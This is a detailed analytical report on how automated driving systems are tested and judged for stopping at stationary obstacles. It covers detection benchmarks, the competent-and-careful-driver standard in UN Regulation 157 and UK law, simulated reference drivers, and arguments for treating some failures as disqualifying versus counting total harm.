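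Lidar methods started from a much lower level. On STU's test recordings, the best earlier method that Li and colleagues list had an average precision of about 5%, and their own method reached 61.3% in April 2026. To train their software, they took recorded scans of empty road and raised patches of the surface to create artificial obstacles. *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* (2026), a later paper, also uses this technique, and 1,764 of its 2,213 training scans contain artificial objects.

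All of these tests use single images or scans, whereas a vehicle receives a continuous stream. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 existing methods on video and found that those processing each image separately give inconsistent results from one image to the next. One of the two new methods it introduced had the best consistency score on Lost and Found, at 54 out of 100.

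| Source | Data | Average precision for pixels or points | Result for whole obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, best method in 2021 | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 85.1% | F1 score 54.2% |
| Rai and colleagues, an existing method called RbA | Street Obstacle Sequences (video) | 86.2% | F1 score 7.5% |
| Delić and colleagues | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 95.5% | Average precision 41.7% |
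| Li and colleagues | STU, test recordings (lidar) | 61.3% | Panoptic quality 25.0% |

The F1 score reflects both missed and false obstacles, and panoptic quality also reflects how well the outlines match. The figures in the last column are therefore not comparable with one another, but each is far below the pixel or point score in the same row.

### Why a score is not a probability of stopping

Large, nearby objects count most toward a pixel score, so a score of 95.5% does not mean that a vehicle would stop for 95.5% of obstacles. If one obstacle covers 9,900 pixels and a distant one covers 100, software that detects only the first finds 99% of the obstacle pixels but half of the obstacles. The distant one matters more for braking, because the vehicle still has room to stop for it.

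Another problem with single-image scores is that software can miss the same obstacle in image after image. Suppose software detects the obstacle in 90% of images, and the vehicle takes ten images while it still has room to stop. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing the obstacle in all ten is one in ten billion. If the software always misses certain types of obstacle, which appear in 10% of images, and always detects the rest, the chance is one in ten. Both systems would score 90%, so the score alone does not show where a real system falls between these extremes.

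Average precision also covers every possible threshold, but a vehicle has to use one threshold at a time, and a change that improves the average can make results worse at a particular threshold. When Delić and colleagues added steps to clean up their results, average precision on one set of Lost and Found images rose from 60.4% to 81.3%. But to catch 95% of obstacle pixels, the software had to flag 11% of harmless pixels, up from 2.5%. A designer who cannot accept many misses might prefer the version without those steps.

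A low score can also be misleading, because a vehicle does not need an exact outline of a sofa to stop for it. It may stop even if its software marks only a third of the sofa. The 41.7% score for individual obstacles does not mean that a vehicle would hit the other 58.3%.

Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark does not guarantee safety and cannot certify software as fit for real roads. To estimate the probability of stopping, testers would have to count complete approaches to an obstacle and check, for each one, whether the system recognised the obstacle in time to stop and then braked hard enough. They would also have to report how often the same settings caused false braking on empty roads.

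## The competent and careful driver as the reference level

If a vehicle stopped for a stationary car in 9,999 out of 10,000 complete approaches, testers would still need a standard to decide whether that is good enough. Regulators use a human driver as the standard. Under paragraph 5.1.1 of Regulation 157, an active lane-keeping system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

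Each term narrows the duty. "Cause" excludes collisions that others bring about, such as when a driver rear-ends a vehicle waiting behind the stopped car. A collision is reasonably foreseeable if a developer could expect it in the conditions where the system operates. It is preventable if a competent and careful human driver would have avoided it. The United Nations uses simulated drivers to determine what is preventable, but gives no figure for how rare a situation must be to count as unforeseeable.

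Competence and care are different qualities. The UK Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2026) points out that average drivers include people who have the skill but do not always take care, as well as people who are distracted or drunk. The reference driver has the skill and always uses it.

Paragraph 5.1.1 also requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another one. This sentence does not mention a human driver, so it covers collisions that the system can avoid but a person could not.

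### Who has to prove what

Under Annex 4 of Regulation 157, the manufacturer must declare that the system is free of unreasonable risk, which means that the overall risk is no higher than with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. It must support this declaration with a hazard analysis and the results of its own validation tests. The authority examines the argument, spot-checks selected hazards, and runs or orders tests. The manufacturer may keep confidential analysis on its own premises but must let the authority inspect it there. It remains responsible for the system's safety after approval.

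The manufacturer must show that the system does not increase risk compared with human driving, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. Good results when other cars cut in therefore cannot offset poor results with stopped cars.

Both comparisons refer only to "manually driven" vehicles, without specifying how skilled the driver is. A manufacturer could therefore try to use the average driver as the reference level, although the definition of unreasonable risk makes that hard to defend.

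In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, explain that the evidence a manufacturer provides depends on the type of requirement. For a specific requirement, such as a minimum following distance, the manufacturer can submit a table of pass/fail test results and show that the tests cover the operational design domain. For a general requirement, such as paragraph 5.1.1, the manufacturer also has to argue, with supporting figures, which collisions are foreseeable and preventable.

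Paragraph 5.2.4 sets a specific duty to stop for a stationary vehicle. The general duty matters more in situations that the specific paragraphs don't cover, such as a load falling from a lorry.

### Two simulated drivers

Annex 3 offers two models of a competent and careful driver as guidance. They apply to cut-ins, cut-outs and sudden braking by the vehicle ahead. A collision counts as preventable if the simulated driver avoids it.

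The annex calls them performance models 1 and 2, but "fixed-delay driver" and "anticipating driver" describe them better.

The fixed-delay driver can brake but cannot steer to avoid a collision. It ignores another vehicle's sideways movements of up to 0.375 m from the centre of the lane, because vehicles normally wander that much. When the vehicle moves farther than that, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Deceleration then takes 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²). If the vehicle ahead brakes, the 0.4 seconds start when its deceleration exceeds 5 m/s².

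In a cut-out at 60 km/h that reveals the stopped car, the fixed-delay driver responds as follows:

| Time after the car ahead has moved 0.375 m | What the driver does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 s | Judges the risk | 6.7 m |
| 0.4 to 1.15 s | Prepares to brake | 12.5 m |
| 1.15 to 1.75 s | Brakes with increasing force | 9.5 m |
| 1.75 to 3.65 s | Brakes at 7.6 m/s² until the vehicle stops | 13.6 m |

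The driver needs about 42 m in total. Simulations in the annex at speeds up to 60 km/h indicate that this driver can always stop for the revealed car when following two seconds behind the car ahead. At 60 km/h, two seconds is a gap of 33 m. Regulation 157 allows the system to follow at 27 m, so a system that uses the minimum gap has less room than the human needs.

The anticipating driver brakes in proportion to the danger. The model compares the distance to the vehicle ahead with two calculated distances, which both allow for a reaction time of 0.75 seconds. The safe distance is enough to stop with comfortable braking of 4 m/s², and the unsafe distance is only just enough to stop with maximum braking of 6 m/s². The risk score is 0 beyond the safe distance, 1 below the unsafe distance, and between 0 and 1 otherwise.

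The model calculates this score in two ways. A proactive score allows for the possibility that the vehicle ahead will suddenly brake at 7 m/s², and includes a margin of 2 m for when both vehicles have stopped. A critical score assumes that the vehicle ahead will keep its present speed. If only the proactive score is above zero, the driver brakes at up to 4 m/s². If the critical score is above zero, the braking is

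4 m/s² + (critical score × 2 m/s²)

For example, when a driver travelling at 100 km/h is 100 m from a stationary car, the safe distance is 117 m and the unsafe distance is 85 m. The critical score is 0.54, so the driver brakes at about 5.1 m/s² after the reaction time. In a cut-in, the model first calculates whether the other vehicle will reach the driver's path before the driver has passed it.

Annex 3 covers only situations in which a system may be unable to avoid a collision, and a stopped car in plain view is not among them. Applying the models to it anyway gives the shortest distances in which the two drivers could stop:

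| Speed | Fixed-delay driver | Anticipating driver, full braking | Minimum detection range for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 42 m | 40 m | 46 m |
| 100 km/h | 91 m | 92 m | 90 m |
| 130 km/h | 138 m | 144 m | 150 m |

The models differ in their delays and braking, but their results are within 6 m of each other and close to the detection ranges that Regulation 157 requires. A system with the minimum range therefore has little distance to spare, whereas a person on a straight road in daylight can see the stopped car from several hundred metres away. Under either model, the person could avoid the collision by a wide margin.

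### The limit for cut-ins

Paragraph 5.2.5.2 shows what an exemption looks like. A system must avoid a vehicle that cuts in at a lower, constant speed, but only if the time to collision (TTC) is long enough:

TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

v_rel is the difference in speed between the two vehicles. The first term is the distance needed to remove that difference by braking at 6 m/s², divided by the difference. The 0.35 seconds allow for a delay before braking.

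At a speed difference of 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s, the limit is 0.69 + 0.35 = 1.04 seconds. The other vehicle is then 8.7 m ahead.

| Speed difference | Minimum TTC | Gap at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.58 s | 1.6 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.04 s | 8.7 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.74 s | 29 m |

The measurement starts when the outer edge of the intruding vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then. With the 0.35 seconds added, the system has at least 1.07 seconds between the first visible movement and braking, which is close to the fixed-delay driver's 1.15 seconds.

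If a vehicle cuts in only 8 m ahead at a speed difference of 30 km/h, the TTC is 0.96 seconds. A collision would not breach this paragraph, but the system still has to respond.

The exemption exists because another driver created the danger and left too little time. Neither reason applies to a stopped car in plain view, which has been in the lane all along, so paragraph 5.2.4 sets no minimum time to collision (TTC).

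### Measuring what is foreseeable

Without a figure for "reasonably foreseeable", a manufacturer and an authority can disagree about which situations count. de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, propose a way to calculate one. They count how often a type of situation occurs per hour of driving and estimate how its parameters, such as the speeds, are distributed. They then look for a range of values that satisfies

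n × (1 − P) = ε

where n is the number of occurrences per hour, P is the probability that the values lie within the range, and ε is a chosen threshold. Anything inside the range is reasonably foreseeable. With ε = 0.01, a vehicle meets a situation outside the range once in 100 hours on average.

They tried this on 63 hours of recordings, in which 20 experienced drivers each drove a 50 km route six times, in daylight and good weather. The drivers approached a slower vehicle 291 times, or 4.6 times an hour. With ε = 0.1, such an approach was foreseeable if the slower vehicle was moving at at least 50% of the approaching vehicle's speed. With ε = 0.01, the limit fell to 13%. A second statistical method, which uses only the most extreme values, gave limits of 62% and 27%.

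A stopped car is moving at 0%, so all four calculations leave it outside the foreseeable range. That result should be rejected, because De Gelder and Op den Camp themselves cite research in which approaches to slower or stationary vehicles account for more than a quarter of two-vehicle crashes in the United States.

The problem lies mainly in the amount of data and the threshold. A threshold of ε per hour requires roughly 1/ε hours of recordings, so 63 hours cannot support a threshold much below 0.01 per hour. This is too lenient for a large fleet, because 1,000 vehicles each driving ten hours a day would meet about 100 "unforeseeable" situations of each type every day. De Gelder and Op den Camp chose the thresholds as illustrations and suggest a much lower one for large-scale use.

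The equation also has many solutions. An analyst could include stopped cars in the range and leave out some very high speeds instead, with the same value of ε. An authority should therefore ask which situations a manufacturer has left out, as well as how many.

### Measuring what is preventable

To measure preventability, de Gelder and Op den Camp simulated an attentive driver whose reaction time varies around an average of 0.92 seconds. This driver brakes at up to 6 m/s² and does not respond to vehicles more than 150 m away. They ran 10,000 simulations of each type of situation, using values drawn from the recorded traffic. Because collisions were rare, they then simulated more of the dangerous cases and corrected the result for how rarely those cases occur.

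| Situation | Collisions in 10,000 ordinary simulations | Corrected estimate of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle cuts in | 24 | 1 in 485 |
| Vehicle ahead slows down | 9 | 1 in 1,280 |
| Approach to a slower vehicle | 0 | 1 in 390,000 |

The last estimate is very uncertain, because its standard error is almost as large as the estimate. It also comes mostly from approaches to moving vehicles. Even so, it suggests that a vehicle that missed one stopped car in 10,000 would be far worse than an attentive driver.

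These averages are a useful benchmark, but a system can match them and still fail where a person would succeed, as long as it does better in other situations of the same type. De Gelder and Op den Camp leave open whether authorities and the public would accept this.

De Gelder and Op den Camp also propose judging each concrete situation separately. They simulate it repeatedly and call a collision preventable if the model driver avoids it more than half the time. If a vehicle ahead loses 85% of its speed at 5 m/s², for example, the collision is preventable at 72 km/h but not at 108 km/h. In all the approaches to slower vehicles that they simulated, at speeds from 72 to 144 km/h, a collision was preventable. They consider this method closer to most people's intuition, but warn that developers could need a long time to satisfy it, which could delay vehicles that would make traffic safer overall.

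The result depends heavily on the simulated driver. At 130 km/h, a driver whose reaction time starts 150 m from the stopped car and who brakes at 6 m/s² has to react within about 1.14 seconds to avoid hitting it. About a fifth of the model's reaction times are longer than that, and in those cases the model driver would hit the car. A real person in daylight would see the car much earlier. The 150 m limit may be harmless in most traffic, but it makes the human reference look too weak in the baseline case.

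Two years later, Op den Camp and de Gelder still described the question of which collisions a competent driver can prevent as an important research topic. They cite a study in which expert assessors judged how well people drove, so that researchers could turn the judgements into formulas. The study has so far covered only the distance drivers keep from the vehicle ahead on motorways. Extending it to every type of situation and to the driving cultures of different European countries would take far more work.

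### Other reference drivers

Waymo uses a simulated driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), which is never drunk or tired and always watches the developing danger. According to de Gelder and Op den Camp, Waymo compares its system with this driver in individual situations and also sets requirements for groups of situations. Real drivers often hit stopped cars because they are looking elsewhere, as in the Culver City crash. Because NIEON never looks away, it is a demanding reference for avoiding a stopped car in plain view.

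The average driver is a much easier standard to meet. The Department for Transport cites Waymo research covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, in which the company's vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, with 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. These figures are strong evidence that the vehicles are safer than average drivers, at least where Waymo operates, but they cannot show whether a careful driver would have avoided the remaining collisions.

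Crash data have the advantage over simulated drivers of recording what happened on real roads. But it is hard to determine from them how a careful driver performs, because investigators may be unable to establish whether a driver who crashed was paying attention, especially if the driver died.

The United Kingdom has made "careful and competent" drivers the legal reference. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write a Statement of Safety Principles, and the transport secretary must consider it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and for roads to be safer than they would be without these vehicles.

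In June 2026, the Department for Transport published a draft of ten safety principles, including that vehicles should predict, detect and respond to hazards. The department proposes the lower of the two permitted levels, "equivalent". The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a note from the law firm CMS.

The choice of level has divided people for years. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered three options:

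- as safe as a competent and careful driver
- as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault
- safer than the average driver

Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed on other points. When an earlier government proposed the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that vehicles could meet this one.

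The department gives practical reasons for not setting a standard above "careful and competent". Nobody has defined a higher standard that a tester could measure, and respondents asked to describe one often listed the same behaviours that others had listed for the lower standard. A stricter British rule would also add to the international requirements and could delay vehicles that would reduce casualties. These are good reasons not to adopt an undefined higher standard, but they do not show that "careful and competent" is high enough.

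The department also decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early deployments will be too small to produce reliable statistics, and collision figures are available only after the vehicles are on the road. The department prefers behaviours that an assessor can test before deployment. The driving-test agency DVSA and the Vehicle Certification Agency have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, initially for pilot services.

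For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering defining the competent and careful driver more specifically, as someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. That is a higher level than passing a driving test, and it gives assessors a real group of people to compare the systems with.

### The 2026 guidance on applying the standard

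The same question came up at the United Nations in 2026, during work on guidance for its new rules on automated driving systems (Regulation 185 and its global counterpart, GTR 26). The rules do not prescribe a single way to show that a system is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver.

On 31 May the United Kingdom proposed an explanation of the competent and careful driver standard (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Manufacturers would have to explain how they determine and apply the standard, and take account of differences between countries. They could compare the system with a reference driver or assess its behaviour.

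The July version, summarised in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept, independent of the technology. It favours no single approach and lets manufacturers combine several. If they use data on real drivers, they should select, process and interpret it appropriately. That makes it harder for a manufacturer to present the average driver as a careful one, although the summary gives no rule for which drivers to exclude.

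Countries also disagreed in May about the timetable, with some wanting to finish the guidance early and others fearing that this would disrupt their national consultations, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). By September the working party on automated vehicles had a revised text, which it sent to the World Forum for consideration in November and possible adoption in March 2027.

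The flexible approach suits rules that have to cover motorways, city streets and vehicles without a steering wheel. A model built for motorway cut-ins is of little use for judging behaviour around a child near a crossing. But two manufacturers could reach different conclusions about the same collision. One might assume a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds, and the other 1.15 seconds. At 60 km/h, the driver with the slower reaction travels 6.7 m further before responding. That can determine whether a collision after a late cut-out counts as preventable, but a collision with a stopped car that has been visible for 300 m is preventable under either assumption.

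### Should a machine get a human's excuses?

When the reference is a human driver, a collision can count as unpreventable even though an automated system could have avoided it. In the cut-out at 60 km/h described earlier, a vehicle following at the minimum gap first detects the stopped car from about 31 m away. The fixed-delay driver needs 42 m to stop and would hit the car at about 47 km/h, so the collision counts as unpreventable. An automated system with a half-second delay could stop in time by braking at about 6.1 m/s².

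In Regulation 157, the United Nations expects systems to prevent some collisions that the model drivers cannot, and the last sentence of paragraph 5.1.1 requires a system to avoid any collision it safely can. However, neither provision has a pass mark. An authority that relied only on the driver models would excuse a system for any collision those drivers could not prevent, even if the system could have safely avoided it.

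Lidar raises a similar question at night, because it supplies its own light and can detect an unlit car that a person would not see. But darkness alone does not make a collision with that car unpreventable, because a careful driver travels slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see is clear. A human driver has a better excuse when something appears suddenly, such as a pedestrian from behind a van. Lidar cannot detect the pedestrian through the van either, so the machine's main advantage there is its faster reaction.

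A common reference level avoids discouraging manufacturers from fitting better sensors. If each vehicle were instead held to the best that its own sensors allow, a manufacturer that fitted lidar could be at fault for a collision that would be excusable in a car with only a camera, so it would have a reason to leave the lidar out. Regulators could still make the common reference stricter than a human for every manufacturer, for example by assuming a shorter reaction time, which is easy to define and measure.

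Some respondents told the British government that "careful and competent" is too low a standard, given what automated vehicles can do. They have a good case when it comes to cut-ins and cut-outs, where a few tenths of a second decide the outcome. But a higher standard would change almost nothing for a stopped car in clear conditions, because an attentive human driver already has time to stop gently.

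In that case the human reference is useful mainly because machines can perform worse than people. An attentive driver does not mistake an overturned lorry for open road, or ignore a parked fire engine because its radar echo resembles that of a bridge. The manufacturer may have a sound technical explanation for either error, but the collision is still preventable because the reference driver would have stopped.

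## The arguments for treating some failures as disqualifying

A vehicle that causes a preventable collision may still prevent many others, so the collision does not necessarily mean the vehicle should be off the road. On one view, an automated vehicle is acceptable if it causes less total harm than the human drivers it replaces. An ethics commission of the German transport ministry called this a "positive balance of risks" in 2017. On the other view, the vehicle must also meet certain minimum requirements, however little total harm it causes.

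The best-known advocates of the second view are Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they accept that a vehicle should do no more harm than human drivers, but they don't think that is enough.

An invented example shows where the views part. Human drivers and an ADS cover the same distance on the same roads in a year, with these results:

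| Serious crashes | Human drivers | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Into visible stationary objects | 5 | 15 |
| All others | 95 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |

If only the total matters, the ADS should replace the human drivers at once, because it prevents 60 serious crashes a year. Advocates of a minimum requirement object because the number in the first row has tripled. They have at least six arguments, and some fit this example much better than others.

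### Duty of care

1. Drivers owe other road users the care that a person of ordinary prudence would take.
2. An attentive driver who hits a visible stopped car has not taken that care and is negligent.
3. A company whose software replaces the driver should take over the driver's duty.
4. Therefore, the company is at fault when its vehicle hits a visible stopped car, however good the vehicle's record is.

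*Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes a legal category of "computer driver", which would avoid disputes over whether driving software is equipment or a driver. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen) proposes letting a court find the computer driver negligent whenever it takes less care than an attentive, unimpaired human would in similar circumstances. US law has not settled the matter.

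The vehicle's record is irrelevant to fault because courts ignore a person's record when they decide guilt. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of a torts textbook, explains that failing to take a precaution may be reasonable if the precaution was too burdensome, but that defense is weak here because the vehicle only had to brake.

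The problem with this argument is that negligence law is mostly about who pays for a crash, not who may drive. A person who runs into a stopped car usually keeps their licence. Koopman and Widen accept that a court may consider someone's history when choosing a penalty, and a ban is one kind of penalty. The company in the example could therefore pay for all 15 crashes and keep its vehicles on the road.

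A defender can reply that one person's lapse reveals little about other drivers, whereas every vehicle in a fleet runs the same software. If one vehicle mistakes a parked lorry for open road, the others probably will too. Taking them out of service is then more like keeping someone with uncorrected poor eyesight off the road than punishing a driver for a mistake. This is a good reply if the failure has a systematic cause, but otherwise the duty of care supports compensation and not disqualification.

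### Diagnosis

1. To stop for a visible stopped car, a vehicle must detect it, judge that it matters and brake. Harder scenarios require the same abilities.
2. Clear conditions do nothing to hinder these abilities, so a failure shows that one of them is deficient.
3. A deficient ability will fail more often when conditions are worse.
4. Therefore, a vehicle that fails the easy case will probably fail harder ones.

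Most people would judge a learner driver this way. France's DGITM reasons similarly about manufacturers. If a manufacturer has neglected a listed scenario, the DGITM suspects that it has neglected others.

But machine errors do not follow human ideas of difficulty. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus. It detected both halves of the bus, tracked only the front half and crashed into the back. An attentive person would not make that mistake, yet it is weak evidence of how well the robotaxi responds to cut-ins or pedestrians. The ADS in the example also contradicts the prediction, since it has 74% fewer crashes of all other kinds than human drivers.

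The objection is also a reason to keep the easy tests. If difficulty differs between people and machines, a vehicle that handles scenarios people find hard may still fail in ones they find easy. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, among reflected red lights, is an edge case for a robotaxi. A human driver would simply see a child, so developers cannot rely on their own sense of what is easy.

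A better version of the argument is about the developer, not the software. Every regulator's list of tests includes stopped cars, so a developer whose vehicle hits one either did not test for this properly or accepted a bad result. How much the failure reveals about the developer depends on how often careful developers make the same mistake.

Suppose that one developer in five tests carelessly, and that 30% of careless developers and 2% of careful ones release a vehicle that repeatedly fails to detect an ordinary car in daylight. Among 1,000 developers, 60 careless and 16 careful ones would release a vehicle with this fault, so the chance that a developer who did so is careless is 79%, up from 20%. If the fault were equally common in both groups, the chance would stay at 20%. These percentages are invented, but careful testing ought to catch such a fault. Failing to detect an overturned lorry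 is weaker evidence of carelessness, because a careful developer might not have thought to test for one.

### Exposure

1. Vehicles meet stopped vehicles all the time.
2. The number of collisions is the number of encounters multiplied by the share that the system misses.
3. Therefore, a miss rate that would be tolerable for a rare hazard causes many crashes here.

The European Commission treats a stopped lead vehicle as part of normal driving. Waymo says its fleet drives so much that even challenging situations happen regularly.

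Suppose that a vehicle in a city has to stop behind another vehicle once a mile. If its ADS handles 99.999% of stopped vehicles correctly, it will miss one in 100,000 and have ten crashes per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, found that human drivers ran into the vehicle ahead 0.43 times per million miles, counting only police-reported two-vehicle crashes on roads other than freeways. The ADS's crash rate would be about 23 times as high. To match the human drivers, it could miss only one stopped vehicle in 2.3 million.

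Someone who cares only about total harm can accept all of this. Frequent misses raise the total, and if misses are too rare to affect it, exposure is no reason to worry about them. In the example, the total of 40 already includes the 15 collisions with stationary objects. Exposure is therefore a reason to require a tiny miss rate, but not to count these crashes more heavily than others.

The argument is more useful as a reason to test early, because a test with a stopped car can reveal the fault before it causes the crashes that a total would count. Crashes also increase as the fleet drives more, so the same rate over ten times the distance would produce 150 crashes instead of 15. Past totals can also mislead because the vehicles share software. Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company can reverse it.

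### No backup

1. An ordinary car with automatic emergency braking hits a stopped car only if the driver and the emergency brake both fail.
2. A driverless vehicle has no driver to notice the obstacle.
3. Therefore, the automated vehicle must be about as reliable on its own as the driver and the emergency brake are together.

Engineering standards have long relied on the driver. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and its "controllability", meaning how well the people involved can prevent the harm. Koopman and Widen consider controllability a potential problem for vehicles without a crew. An engineer can give a fault a lower rating if a driver could easily brake in time, but that reasoning doesn't apply when nobody is driving.

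Developers can object that driverless vehicles do have backups, such as overlapping sensors, a separate emergency brake and remote staff. Remote staff are little help when a vehicle misses an obstacle. Waymo's vehicles can contact a person for information in uncommon situations, but failing to detect a stopped car would not trigger a request.

A separate emergency brake is a much better answer. If it prevented two-thirds of the stationary-object crashes in the example, those crashes would fall from 15 to 5 and the total from 40 to 30. The brake would have to work independently of the driving system, since one that relies on the same camera and software may miss the same lorry. It would also have to be switched on. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency brake on the test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

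In many situations, other road users can also prevent a crash. If a robotaxi pulls out too early, an approaching driver may brake. A parked fire engine cannot move out of the way, so the approaching vehicle has to avoid the collision by itself. This is a good reason for regulators to treat stationary obstacles strictly, although the requirement should apply to the whole vehicle, including its backup systems, and not only to the main driving software.

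### Fairness

1. A benefit to one person does not cancel an avoidable injury to another person who never accepted the risk.
2. A vehicle that hits stationary objects more often than human drivers do creates new risk for people near those objects, such as road workers and ambulance crews.
3. Therefore, a lower total does not justify the vehicle's collisions with stationary objects.

Koopman and Widen call this problem risk transfer. They cite a 2020 ethics report for the European Commission, which recommended that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who suggested that a vehicle may be unacceptable if it kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, even though it saves 900 lives overall.

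Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines a more extreme case in which annual deaths on US roads fall from about 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, killed by a speeding vehicle that has just run a red light. Koopman doesn't expect this to happen, but argues that few people would celebrate the 30,000 lives saved.

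The thought experiment is persuasive, but it combines three things that people object to: the victims are children, the vehicles break the law, and the harm falls on one group. These objections apply less to collisions with stopped cars. Most motorists are stopped only some of the time, so the ADS in the example might raise their risk while stopped but still cut their overall risk by more than half. A tow-truck operator who works beside stopped vehicles all day could face up to three times the risk and benefit much less. The fairness argument is therefore strong for roadside crews and fairly weak for most motorists.

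Keeping the ADS off the road would also cause harm, in the form of 60 additional serious crashes a year. The victims would be just as real, even though nobody can name them in advance. Advocates of a minimum requirement can answer that the company could instead repair the fault or keep the vehicles off certain roads. Koopman and Widen are particularly concerned about patterns of harm that a company could reduce at reasonable cost. If no such remedy existed, it would be much harder to justify the 60 crashes to their victims on grounds of fairness.

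### Testability and public trust

1. Regulators have to decide before deployment, using evidence that other people can check.
2. A test with a stopped car is easy to repeat, and anyone can see whether the vehicle hit it.
3. If vehicles fail such a simple test on real roads, people will stop trusting them and their benefits will be lost.
4. Therefore, passing the test should be a condition of deployment.

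The alternative to such tests is to predict future harm. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains that even setting a safety target is difficult, because it should reflect the vehicle's operating conditions and who bears the risk, and that developers must then decide before deployment whether a vehicle will meet it.

There is some evidence that trust is fragile. According to Teoh and colleagues, two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes responsible. Neither crash involved a stopped car. One was Uber's fatal crash in 2018, and in the other, in 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path.

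Public reaction depends heavily on publicity, though. Smart Cities Dive reports that Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), wants people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by a viral video or an isolated incident. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Adkins says people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the record of human drivers.

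Koopman partly concedes the point in a reply to a reader, predicting that people will compare robotaxis with human drivers incident by incident because society will demand it, not because it is the best approach on utilitarian grounds. This political prediction gives companies a strong reason to avoid such crashes, but it does not show that a regulator should exclude a vehicle that saves lives.

The argument from testability is the stronger of the two because it does not depend on public opinion. Its weakness is that a fault can be easy to test for but unimportant. Hitting a stopped car is both important and easy to test for, but this is not true of every item on a checklist.

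### The case for counting total harm

RAND, a US research organisation, published the best-known argument for judging vehicles by total harm. Its researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions in the short term, and in all the conditions the researchers explored in the long term. The difference was thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

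Suppose, in round numbers, that 40,000 people a year die on the roads and that automated vehicles drive a quarter of all miles 10% more safely than people. They would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, so each year of waiting would mean 1,000 more deaths. Kalra, quoted in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, calls waiting for flawless cars "a clear example of the perfect being the enemy of the good".

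Critics doubt that anyone could tell whether a new vehicle is 10% safer. Koopman and Widen point out that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous types of road as on the safest. A vehicle driven only on easy roads could look far safer than it is.

A vehicle's other equipment can also hide a problem. Koopman and Widen cite Goodall's analysis of early users of a driver-assistance feature, whose estimated crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than off. Their cars still crashed much less than the average US car, which had fewer safety features, so a comparison with the average car would have made the feature seem responsible for safety that came from elsewhere.

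Others argue that a statistical benefit does not entitle companies to expose people to risk. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier presents a comparison with medicine, where a drug company cannot escape the rules for trials by arguing that people would die of cancer anyway. The analogy is imperfect, since a ban on automated vehicles leaves people exposed to human drivers, but patients in a trial, unlike other road users, agree to take part. Schneier finds both sides compelling.

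The public may also expect far more than a 10% improvement. Koopman and Widen cite research by Liu and colleagues suggesting that people might tolerate vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would require a hundredfold improvement.

None of this refutes RAND's main finding, but that finding is about how well autonomous vehicles must perform on average. Vehicles can meet a requirement to stop for visible stopped cars without being nearly perfect, and the requirement leads to more deaths only if it delays deployment.

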